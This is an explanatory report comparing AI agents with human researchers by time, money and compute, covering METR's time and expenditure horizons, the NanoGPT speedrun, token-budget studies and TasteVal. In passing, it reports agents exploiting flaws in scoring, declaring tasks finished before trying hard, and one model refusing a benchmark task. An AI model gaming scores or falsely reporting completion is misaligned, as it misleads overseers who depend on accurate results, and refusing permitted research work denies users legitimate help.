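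Even if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, AI progress may not be steady, because difficulty for an AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

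Researchers also do many tasks that software cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. A work-week horizon on gradable tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a week of work that software cannot grade.

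Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data from AI companies' own work. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's internal tasks, and 177 times the figure of about 9 minutes from Google's. However, Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, not from a METR measurement.

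Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap. If nobody could complete 15% of the jobs that staff give to agents, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. In METR's formula with β = 1, that alone would make the 80% horizon a quarter as long. This is much smaller than the observed factor of 133, so the difference between tidy test tasks and everyday research probably matters too.

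### When both must wait for the same training run

Comparisons at equal hours are hardest to interpret when much of the time is spent waiting. Suppose a researcher plans an experiment and writes the code in 6 hours, then starts a training run and needs the result before planning the next experiment. An AI does the planning and coding in 18 minutes, twenty times as fast, but its training run takes as long as the researcher's. If the run lasts r hours, the AI completes each cycle (6 + r)/(0.3 + r) times as fast.

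| Length of training run | Researcher's cycle | AI's cycle | AI's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 h 10 min | 28 min | 13 |
| 1 hour | 7 h | 1 h 18 min | 5.4 |
| 12 hours | 18 h | 12 h 18 min | 1.5 |
| 1 week | 174 h | 168 h 18 min | 1.03 |

In every row, the AI's active work takes a twentieth as long as the researcher's, but its advantage in elapsed time almost vanishes when the runs are long. With 12-hour runs, even an AI that wrote code instantly would be only 1.5 times as fast as the researcher. An eight-hour benchmark such as RE-Bench has room only for short runs, where fast coding helps most, so its results may not carry over to research in which each experiment takes a week.

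The table assumes that the researcher is always there when a run ends. In practice, a person might start a 12-hour run in the evening and read the result the next morning, so each cycle takes a full day. The AI would then complete nearly two cycles for each one the person completes, and most of its lead would come from working at night.

While a training run is under way, the researcher can work on another project, and the AI can prepare many other experiments and run them side by side. A laboratory with plenty of spare chips would therefore get much more from the AI's speed than the table shows, though any one line of experiments would still advance only as fast as its training runs. If chips are scarce, the extra experiments have to wait. A shortage of chips also affects whether AI could sharply accelerate research as a whole.

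People can also be the slow step. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 agent runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice they take at least one to two weeks, and doubling the agents' speed would barely shorten that, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and human reviewers have to check whether agents passed by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

### When elapsed time is the right unit

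Elapsed time is the right unit when finishing early is valuable in itself. If two laboratories race to the same result, the one that finishes second may gain little from having spent less money. A company with a security flaw needs to fix it before attackers find it, so a fix that takes an hour can be better than a cheaper one that takes a month.

The pace of a field is also measured over elapsed time. In October 2026, METR assessed how fast Anthropic's AI was improving in calendar time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put the pace at about twice the historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Measuring pace this way doesn't require knowing how many agents ran or how long a person would have taken over each task. Attributing the pace to AI is harder, and METR's figure for AI's share of the acceleration,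 "perhaps ≈80%", was a guess.

Someone waiting for an answer may care only about how good it is and how long it takes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports both for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. In simulations, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

METR does not publish exact running times for agents because they vary greatly with the company that serves the model and with the agent's setup. Elapsed time also does not account for cost. If a thousand copies working together finish a task in an hour, they take as long as a single copy that finishes it in an hour, but they cost a thousand times as much if the cost per copy is the same.

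## Holding money fixed

If both sides get the same budget, the cost of every extra copy of an AI agent counts against it. The main measure for these comparisons is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the person. If an agent's horizon on a problem is $3,000, a company with $2,000 to spend should choose the agent, and a company with $5,000 should choose the person.

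In *Expenditure Horizon*, a study from July 2026, METR tried the measure on a problem that people had been working on for two years.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every contestant uses eight H100 GPUs and must reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Contestants may change almost everything else about the training. Each record is a new version of a shared program, so contestants build on one another's work. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half.

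METR chose the speedrun partly because results are cheap to check and progress has been regular. The speedrun also has some connection to commercial AI research. Its contestants invented Muon for it, a method for updating a model during training that other developers have since widely adopted. But the contest's model is far smaller than any frontier model. In an earlier note, METR (2026) classified the records by where their ideas came from and found that early contestants mostly imported or adapted known techniques, while later ones increasingly had to invent their own.

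### What a 1% gain costs people

To draw the human curve, METR needed to know what people spend on each 1% cut in training time. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six records took an estimated 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%.

METR also had an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind the records and estimate the hours. The judge's average was 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records were well below what the contributors remembered. METR multiplied the judge's figures by 1.58 to correct for this, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

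This is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone means the cost could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. Individual records vary much more. One took 5 hours for a 1.3% gain and another took 16 hours for 0.3%, a fourteenfold difference in hours per 1% gain.

METR's total of 1,650 hours for all contestants over two years also leaves out some human effort. It excludes about 500 further hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, the work of researchers whose papers inspired some records, and the work of people who tried to set a record and never did. METR left out GPU costs as well, but these were small, and one of the two contributors said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each of them spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, or roughly $280 per record,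 compared with about $3,600 of labour.

METR treats the human curve as a straight line, meaning that each 1% improvement costs the same. This is surprising because improvements usually get harder to find. In a standard economic model of research, efficiency A grows at the rate R·A^(−β), where R is research effort and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Each doubling of A multiplies the cost of the next 1% improvement by 2^β. That cost hardly changed as efficiency doubled, cutting training time from three minutes to one and a half, so β was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

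### What the agents achieved

METR ran six AI models as agents, starting from record 78, a March 2026 program that trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000 in tokens and GPU time. The agents had continuous access to 32 GPUs, and the software around them prompted them to keep going, because agents often declare a task finished before they have tried very hard.

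Experiments took about 70–90% of the money in most runs. METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste and that a better one would cost much less, but it does not expect the savings to change the expenditure horizons dramatically, because the agents' curves were already fairly flat where they met the human line.

The agents' records exaggerated their progress because training times vary slightly from run to run, and an agent that tests hundreds of programs will find some that look faster by luck. METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The reruns showed no gain for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, a gain of about 1% for GPT-5.5, and a gain of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, for Opus 4.8. The two models without gains had horizons of zero, and the other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

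At $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8's gain would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. A laboratory that spent the full $10,000 on the run would have paid nearly three times that.

Some of the gain was also of little use. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review ten changes, five from each of the two best models. The maintainer called three good, would have accepted four others, though they were less general, and rejected three. One of the good ones was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs, which the agent found by measuring how long each training step took. Another, from Opus 4.8, gave the last stage of training a larger share of the steps and cut the total by about 60.

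Two of the rejected changes were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The third had no effect on speed. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less likely to help with other models. The acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The published horizons, however, use the full gains.

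### How much the horizon depends on the human estimate

METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models, once assuming a lower cost for the human and once a higher one. Multiplying its figures also gives the size of each agent's gain when the human caught up.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
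| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that an error in the human cost should affect the horizon more than it affects the gain. That is true when the assumed human cost rises from $2,500 to $10,000. Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples, while the gain barely changes because the agent has almost stopped improving.

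But if the cost is $1,000, both numbers fall sharply. People would then improve the program so cheaply that they would overtake the agent once it had spent its first few dollars on easy improvements, and GPT-5.5 would rank ahead of Opus 4.8. The $3,300 horizon therefore depends heavily on a wage and on hours that two people recalled from memory. Under all three assumptions, the results still support METR's broader conclusion that these agents, working alone, had little effect on progress in the speedrun, into which people had put about $250,000 of labour. People working with agents might do better than either alone, but the study did not test this.

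### Why doubling the budget does not double the gain

If an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, a laboratory usually can't double the gain by running it twice. In the apple-picking model, this is because the agent picks faster than the person but can reach only some of the apples.

Suppose the agent can reach 10% of the apples (λ = 0.1) and picks at a rate of r_A = 1 per $1,000, while the person picks at r_H = 0.02 per $1,000. These invented values give the following shares of the tree.

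| Money spent | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| $2,000 | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| $5,000 | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| $10,000 | 10.0% | 18.1% |

With the first $1,000, the agent achieves three times as much as the human researcher. The second $1,000 adds only 2.3 percentage points, because the agent has already made most of the easy gains. Starting a fresh copy of the agent does not help, since it can make only the same gains. The human catches up when each has spent about $5,240, which is called the agent's expenditure horizon.

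The model also predicts that an agent's advantage will shrink after earlier work by agents, but not after earlier work by people. People pick high and low apples alike, so the share of the remaining apples within the agent's reach stays the same, whereas agents remove only the low ones. This matters for the NanoGPT results because an AI had already set at least one record before number 78, which may have left less for METR's agents to find.

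With an older starting point, models could have reused known improvements. When METR tried starting from record 12, from November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and METR did not use those runs as evidence. No model's output showed knowledge of the records after number 78.

The agents' curves flattened much as the apple-picking model predicts, but not exactly. The newer AI models gained a roughly constant amount each time their spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars, whereas in the apple-picking model the gain from each doubling eventually shrinks towards zero. The agents may have had no fixed limit on what they could find, or $10,000 may have been too little to reveal one.

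### Cost saving and cost per success

The expenditure horizon is a poor guide to how much to spend on an agent. In the apple example, a laboratory that spends $5,240 on the agent gets the same result as if it had spent that money on a person, so it saves nothing.

The laboratory should stop paying for the agent earlier, when another dollar would achieve as much if spent on the person, and have the person finish the project. In the example, that happens at about $1,690. By then the agent has picked 8.2% of the apples, which would have cost $4,260 in human labour, so the laboratory has saved about $2,560. METR calls this amount the **cost saving** and considers it a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate. The two are close when an agent makes all its progress almost at once and then stops.

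**Cost per success**, the cost of pass described earlier, suits tasks with a definite pass mark, such as fixing a bug. It is less useful for the speedrun, where a faster program is always better. It also assumes that an agent that fails might succeed on the next try. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and an agent passes half of its attempts on a set of tasks. Its average cost per success is then $20. But if it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, a success costs $10 on the tasks it can do, and spending more won't produce one on the others.

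A laboratory can avoid some of that waste by sending each task to whoever is cheaper. METR describes a version of the measure by Erol and colleagues (2025) that takes the lowest cost per success for each problem among all available models and a qualified human expert. The average across a set of problems measures the cost of solving the whole set when each problem can go to either a model or a human. But choosing in advance requires knowing which tasks the agent will fail.

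### Newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the July study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. All three appear in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Prime Intellect, which sells computing power, made 153 runs with 18 models on a different version of the contest. Contestants in this version try to reach the target loss in fewer steps, mainly by changing the optimiser, the rule for updating the model during training.

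Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and the older Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%, so newer models were not always better. Fable 5 kept improving after the first day, reducing the steps its best program needed from 3,010 at 24 hours to 2,726 at 8.7 days. Prime Intellect reports the agents' working time and tokens but not their cost in dollars, so these results can't be converted into expenditure horizons.

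METR (2026) continued to use the speedrun in September, when it included a constrained version, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, among five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because it performed strongly on this version. The July horizons therefore probably understate what the best current models can do for a given amount of money.

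METR suggests that if agents come to beat people at every budget, evaluators could describe agents as it described people, by how many dollars they need for each 1% gain.

### Which price to use

The cost of an agent depends on whose money is counted. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 spent two weeks on the optimiser version of the contest and reached a best result of 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. They used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, which would cost $35,000 at $2.50 an hour. But the company used its own idle chips, so apart from tokens, the experiments may have cost it little more than electricity.

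An outside customer pays the list price for tokens and the rental price for GPUs. A company that runs its own model pays only what it costs to produce the tokens, which may be much less than the list price. If a laboratory is short of chips, an agent's experiments take the place of other experiments, so the relevant price is the opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best use the laboratory gave up.

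An invented example shows how much this can matter. An agent's run costs $10,000 at list and rental prices, 80% of it for experiments. The developer can produce the tokens for 40% of their list price. In a laboratory short of chips, each GPU-hour is worth three times its rental price.

| Who is paying | Tokens | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customer | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
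| Model's developer, renting GPUs for experiments | $800 | $8,000 | $8,800 |
| Outside customer with idle GPUs | $2,000 | about $0 | about $2,000 |
| Model's developer, short of chips | $2,400 | $24,000 | $26,400 |

Cheap tokens help the developer only a little because most of the money goes on experiments, so the value of the GPUs matters far more. That value would matter much less for a researcher who, like the speedrun contributors, used a few hundred dollars of computing per record.

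The opportunity cost is the right price for a laboratory deciding how to divide its chips between agents and human researchers. It is the hardest price to observe from outside, because it depends on experiments that were never run. Published studies therefore generally have to use market prices, which may understate what agents cost the laboratories with the most demand for computing.

### Wages, failed attempts and checking

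Human labour has no single price either. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to a salary of $300,000 a year, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. A researcher who earned $1 million a year would cost about $500 an hour. If that researcher worked no faster, each 1% on the speedrun would cost $8,000, close to METR's highest assumption. The choice of wage alone could therefore move Opus 4.8's horizon from $3,300 most of the way to $14,400. A better-paid researcher may work faster, though, which would offset some of the difference.

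The total cost should include failed attempts for both human researchers and AI agents. The speedrun contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and their estimates include those hours. The agents' bills also include their failed experiments.

The agents' bills do not include the time people spent checking the results. Software could reject most of the roughly 650 programs that GPT-5.5 wrote. If a person had needed 15 minutes to check each program, that would have cost about $24,000, more than twice the run's budget.

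GDPval, a test of AI models on professional work, has cost measures that include expert review and human rework, as METR describes. The basic calculation is simple. Suppose an AI attempt costs m, a review costs v, and a person would charge h for the whole job. If the AI's work is acceptable with probability w, and a person redoes the job whenever it is not, the expected cost of trying the AI first is

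m + v + (1 − w)h

Trying the AI saves money only when the cost of an attempt plus its review (m + v) is less than the success rate times the cost of human labour (wh). Suppose a job would cost $2,400 in human labour, an AI attempt costs $100 and a review costs $300. The AI is then worth trying if it succeeds more than one time in six. If it succeeds one time in ten, it seems cheaper than human labour at $1,000 per success, but including the review raises that to $4,000. The true cost is higher still if reviewers sometimes accept bad work, because someone then has to pay for the consequences.

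### Whether the longest tasks are becoming more expensive

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether rising time horizons, which METR measures with ample spending, were hiding rising costs. If horizons triple each year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, agents stay as competitive with people on cost as before. If the cost grows faster, agents become less competitive on their longest tasks, even as their abilities improve.

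Ord measured this with an hourly cost, which is the cost of a task divided by the time a person would need for it. He used a METR chart of time horizon against cost for several models rather than METR's total spending on each model, because METR told him that spending often continues long after a model has stopped improving. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Agents were much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Since an agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon, o3's cost per success would be about $700 for each hour of human work.

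Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that part of the growth in horizons came from higher spending and that practical use would lag further and further behind the headline trend.

Ord acknowledged that the evidence for this was moderate at best. He had data on only a few models, did not plot their costs against their release dates, and suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. One reader replied that the analysis depended entirely on METR's tests and might reflect their quirks. The analysis also compared agents at a single moment, and the cost of a given ability can fall quickly after a model first achieves it.

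Later work supports both Ord's concern and this last objection. According to Gundlach and colleagues (2026), whom METR quotes, a fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, but "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure". Anthropic's 2026 models show how quickly prices can fall. Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks at half the price per token (Buntz, 2026). The price per token can mislead if a model uses more tokens, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* also found that Opus 5 cost less per task than Fable 5, though still more than most other models.

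The high initial cost matters more the longer it lasts. Suppose that when an AI can first do a new type of task, it costs three times what a person would charge. If that price falls tenfold each year, the AI will match the human price in about six months. If it only halves each year, this will take about 19 months, and by then the newest models may be doing longer tasks that also start out expensive.

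## Holding computation fixed: thinking and experiments

Prices change from month to month, so an evaluator may prefer to fix computation instead of money. The evaluator must then specify whether the limit applies to inference compute, experiment compute or both. A human researcher who works without AI uses only experiment compute.

Computation used for thinking and computation used for experiments can partly replace each other. A researcher who thinks harder before each experiment may need fewer experiments, and one with plenty of chips can try ideas out instead of reasoning about them. A study that limits only one kind of computation therefore favours whoever uses more of the other.

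### How scores rise with tokens

Evaluators usually limit inference compute with a token budget. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that agents' success on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the budget. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Under a smaller budget, those tasks would have looked too hard for the agents.

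In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks with unusually large compute budgets. When a model's working memory filled up, software replaced the older part with a summary so the model could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement.

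| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

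Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, where AISI puts the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens at about 25%. The gains there were small because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly moved even though the usual budget is tiny. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain of the five, since it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

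Some of these gains would be hard to reproduce in research. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told which answers were wrong, but only 9.3 when it was not, and there is seldom anyone who already knows the answer to an open research problem. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

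### What a fixed cap does to the gap between models

A cap on computation can hide the difference between an older and a newer model. Suppose both need a million tokens for each hour a task would take a person, and the older model can complete tasks of up to 4 hours while the newer one can complete tasks of up to 20 hours. With 2.5 million tokens, both are limited to 2.5-hour tasks and look equal. With 50 million, the newer model can complete tasks five times as long as the older one can.

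AISI's results show a milder version of this effect. On its cybersecurity tasks, one recent model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the same increase in tokens raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The gap between that model and the frontier therefore grew from about 80 minutes to about 10 hours.

The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months under the lower cap, it would double about every three months under the higher one.

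A token cap restricts long tasks most because they need the most tokens. Across AISI's tasks and METR's, the smallest number of tokens used in a successful run rises roughly as a power of the time a person needs, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens were the only limit, raising the cap 20-fold would allow tasks 20 to 70 times as long. The frontier horizon rose only sevenfold, so ability must have been a limit too. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The token counts in this rule rise more steeply than AISI's exponents allow, so it can only be a rough guide.

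In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of where newer models improve, the newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. An evaluation with a small budget can detect lower token use but misses many of the harder tasks that only the newer models can solve.

In other cases, a cap exaggerates the difference between systems. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares Codex and Terminus-2, two harnesses (software that runs a model as an agent). At the standard time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. Most of the difference disappeared when the limits were up to 32 times as long, which suggests that Codex's advantage was mainly speed.

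Raising a limit has no effect if the agent stops before reaching it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which compares agents and people on fourteen open-ended computing problems, therefore sets a target of 100 million tokens and resumes any session that ends sooner.

### Comparing an AI's computation with a brain's

People do not use tokens, so a token budget cannot put a person and an AI on equal terms. One idea is to convert the computation of both into arithmetic operations. Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate the figure for the brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Estimates that start from the brain's known mechanisms mostly fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, but gave a chance of under 10% that a computer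 would need more than 10^21.

This range is too wide for a useful comparison. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, at about two operations per parameter, performs about 2 × 10^18 operations over ten million tokens. A brain at work for 40 hours would perform 1.4 × 10^18 operations on the low estimate and 1.4 × 10^22 on the high one. The AI has therefore used either about 1.4 times as much computation as the researcher or about 1/7,000 as much.

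Even an exact figure for the brain's computation would change few decisions. Carlsmith asked how powerful a computer would have to be to match the brain if it had the right software, which is different from counting anything the brain does. A laboratory also can't buy, sell or save a brain's operations. It pays a salary for hours of work, so no research project would become cheaper or faster if neuroscientists raised their estimates a thousandfold. Forecasters have used such estimates to guess when computers might be powerful enough to match people, but now that AI systems do research tasks, testing them directly is more informative.

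### TasteVal: equal time on the same chip

Experiment compute is easier to equalise than thinking compute, because people and AIs can run experiments on the same chips. In TasteVal, the October 2026 benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, people and AIs get the same amount of GPU time, and the result depends on how well they choose what to do with it.

The work is split between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, either a human expert or the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, an agent that always runs Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 GPU and reports what happened. The Coder is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. One AI monitor rejects instructions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions to follow them, and another rejects reports in which the Coder gives advice or discloses hidden test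 scores.

This split is meant to separate judgement from programming skill. It does not seem to have held models back. Opus 4.8 used GPU time about as efficiently when it did both jobs itself as when it worked through the Coder.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no one can train a model on them. The tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and protecting models against hostile prompts. In one published example, which the benchmark does not use, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score measures how well the model predicts good-quality text in all nine. Researchers can see their score on one set of such text, but the final result comes from another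 set that they never see.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model made six runs per task, and its result is the average of the six. The study therefore compares a typical AI run with the best of about three experts.

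A run ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The GPU clock runs only while the chip is busy, and the Researcher can run only one experiment at a time. Thinking doesn't count toward the 40 GPU-hours, whether it is measured in the model's tokens or the expert's working time. The median expert worked for 67 hours, while the median model run took 48.

### The compute multiplier

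Let C_H(s) be the GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score of s, and C_A(s) the GPU-hours the AI needs. The compute multiplier is

C_H(s) / C_A(s)

with s set at the final score of whichever side did worse. This is the relative cost from METR's list of metrics, with GPU-hours as the unit of cost.

In the example Jaffe and Sherburn give, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 GPU-hours. The model passes 1 after 20 GPU-hours and finishes at 1.5. The expert's final score is lower, so s is 1 and the compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. They also calculate a performance multiplier, which ignores compute and compares the final scores. Here it is 1.5.

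If the model does worse than the expert, the multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the model's final score, divided by the model's total time. For example, if the model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours and the expert passed 0.6 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows a selection. The last column, the multiplier times 40, gives the number of GPU-hours an expert would need to do as well as the model did with 40.

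| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (expert = 1) | Expert's equivalent GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 4.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 64 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 69 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 92 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval is entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gives nearly the same multiplier, 2.25. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's results can differ by orders of magnitude between them.

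An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the Coder and GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Most of the difference is wages, because each side's 40 GPU-hours cost only $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used. On the four tasks for which they plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at every observed budget, so it has no finite expenditure horizon on those tasks.

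Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the figure of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 indirectly. They compare the newest models with Opus 5.0, then multiply by an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts. They do this because once a model passes the experts' best score, a direct comparison measures only how quickly it reached that score, not any further improvement. They assume that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score. The growth rate hardly changed when they compared every model with the experts directly, but the level of 2.3 depends more on this assumption.

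### Why one trend is almost five times as fast as the other

Before December 2025, frontier models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, about as fast as their final score. It now doubles every 3.0 months, while the final score's doubling time of 14.6 months shows no significant change.

Both trends can be right because an extra GPU-hour raises the score much less late in a project than early on. A model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may therefore have needed far less compute to reach the expert's score.

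Suppose that every doubling of GPU-hours adds 0.1 to an expert's score, so that the expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is twice as efficient scores 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 10% higher than the expert's. If the model's successors doubled their efficiency every three months, final scores would rise by 0.1 each time. Raising the final score from 1.0 to 2.0 would take ten doublings, or two and a half years.

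The actual results follow this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the expert's equivalent GPU-hours doubled twice, and the final score rose by about 55% per doubling. The gain per doubling fell to about 26% between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, and to about 9% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. These are rough figures for individual models, but the decline is large. As models have reached the flat part of the curve, steady gains in score have corresponded to more and more compute.

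If this explanation is right, the two trends should move closer together for shorter runs, because the curves are steeper early on. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated both trends as if each run had ended early. With less GPU time, the compute multiplier doubled more slowly and the final score doubled faster. The score's doubling time was 11.6 months at 10 GPU-hours and 10.5 months at 5.

The sudden acceleration in December 2025 may not be only an effect of the unit. The final scores show their strongest sign of a break on the same date, 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The break is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but a test on so few models could easily miss a real change. The 3.0-month figure is also uncertain, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

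Jaffe and Sherburn prefer the compute multiplier because forecasters can use it directly in models of AI progress. It also better suits a laboratory that wants to know how much hardware an AI's judgement can replace. With Opus 5.5 directing experiments like these, one chip would do the work of 2.3 chips under the experts, provided the extra chips let the experts work faster rather than just run more experiments in parallel. Someone who wants better results than the experts can get will care more about the final score, on which Opus 5.5 leads by 14%.

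The ratio of two final scores also depends on where the scale's zero is set. TasteVal sets it at the result of a deliberately weak solution. A stronger solution would have put the experts and the models closer to zero and changed the ratio between their scores. The compute multiplier doesn't have this problem, because GPU-hours have a natural zero.

### Thinking longer to experiment less

Because TasteVal does not count tokens, a model can raise its multiplier by thinking more. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest.

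Jaffe and Sherburn then made Opus 5.0 think even more on six of the tasks. In a variant called Super-Think, it had to keep generating tokens during an experiment until it reached 200,000 or the experiment finished. It began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results, list conditions for abandoning an experiment and search the literature more widely. It was 1.38 times as efficient with GPU time as at the highest ordinary setting, and the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency.

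Even if the gain is real, it may not be worth the money. At 1.38 times the efficiency, a result that took 40 GPU-hours would take 29, saving about $28 at $2.50 an hour. The extra thinking cost roughly $140 a run, judging from the cost of Opus 5.5. GPU time would have to cost about five times as much for the saving to cover the tokens. But a laboratory that is in a hurry or has no idle chips might still pay for more thinking.

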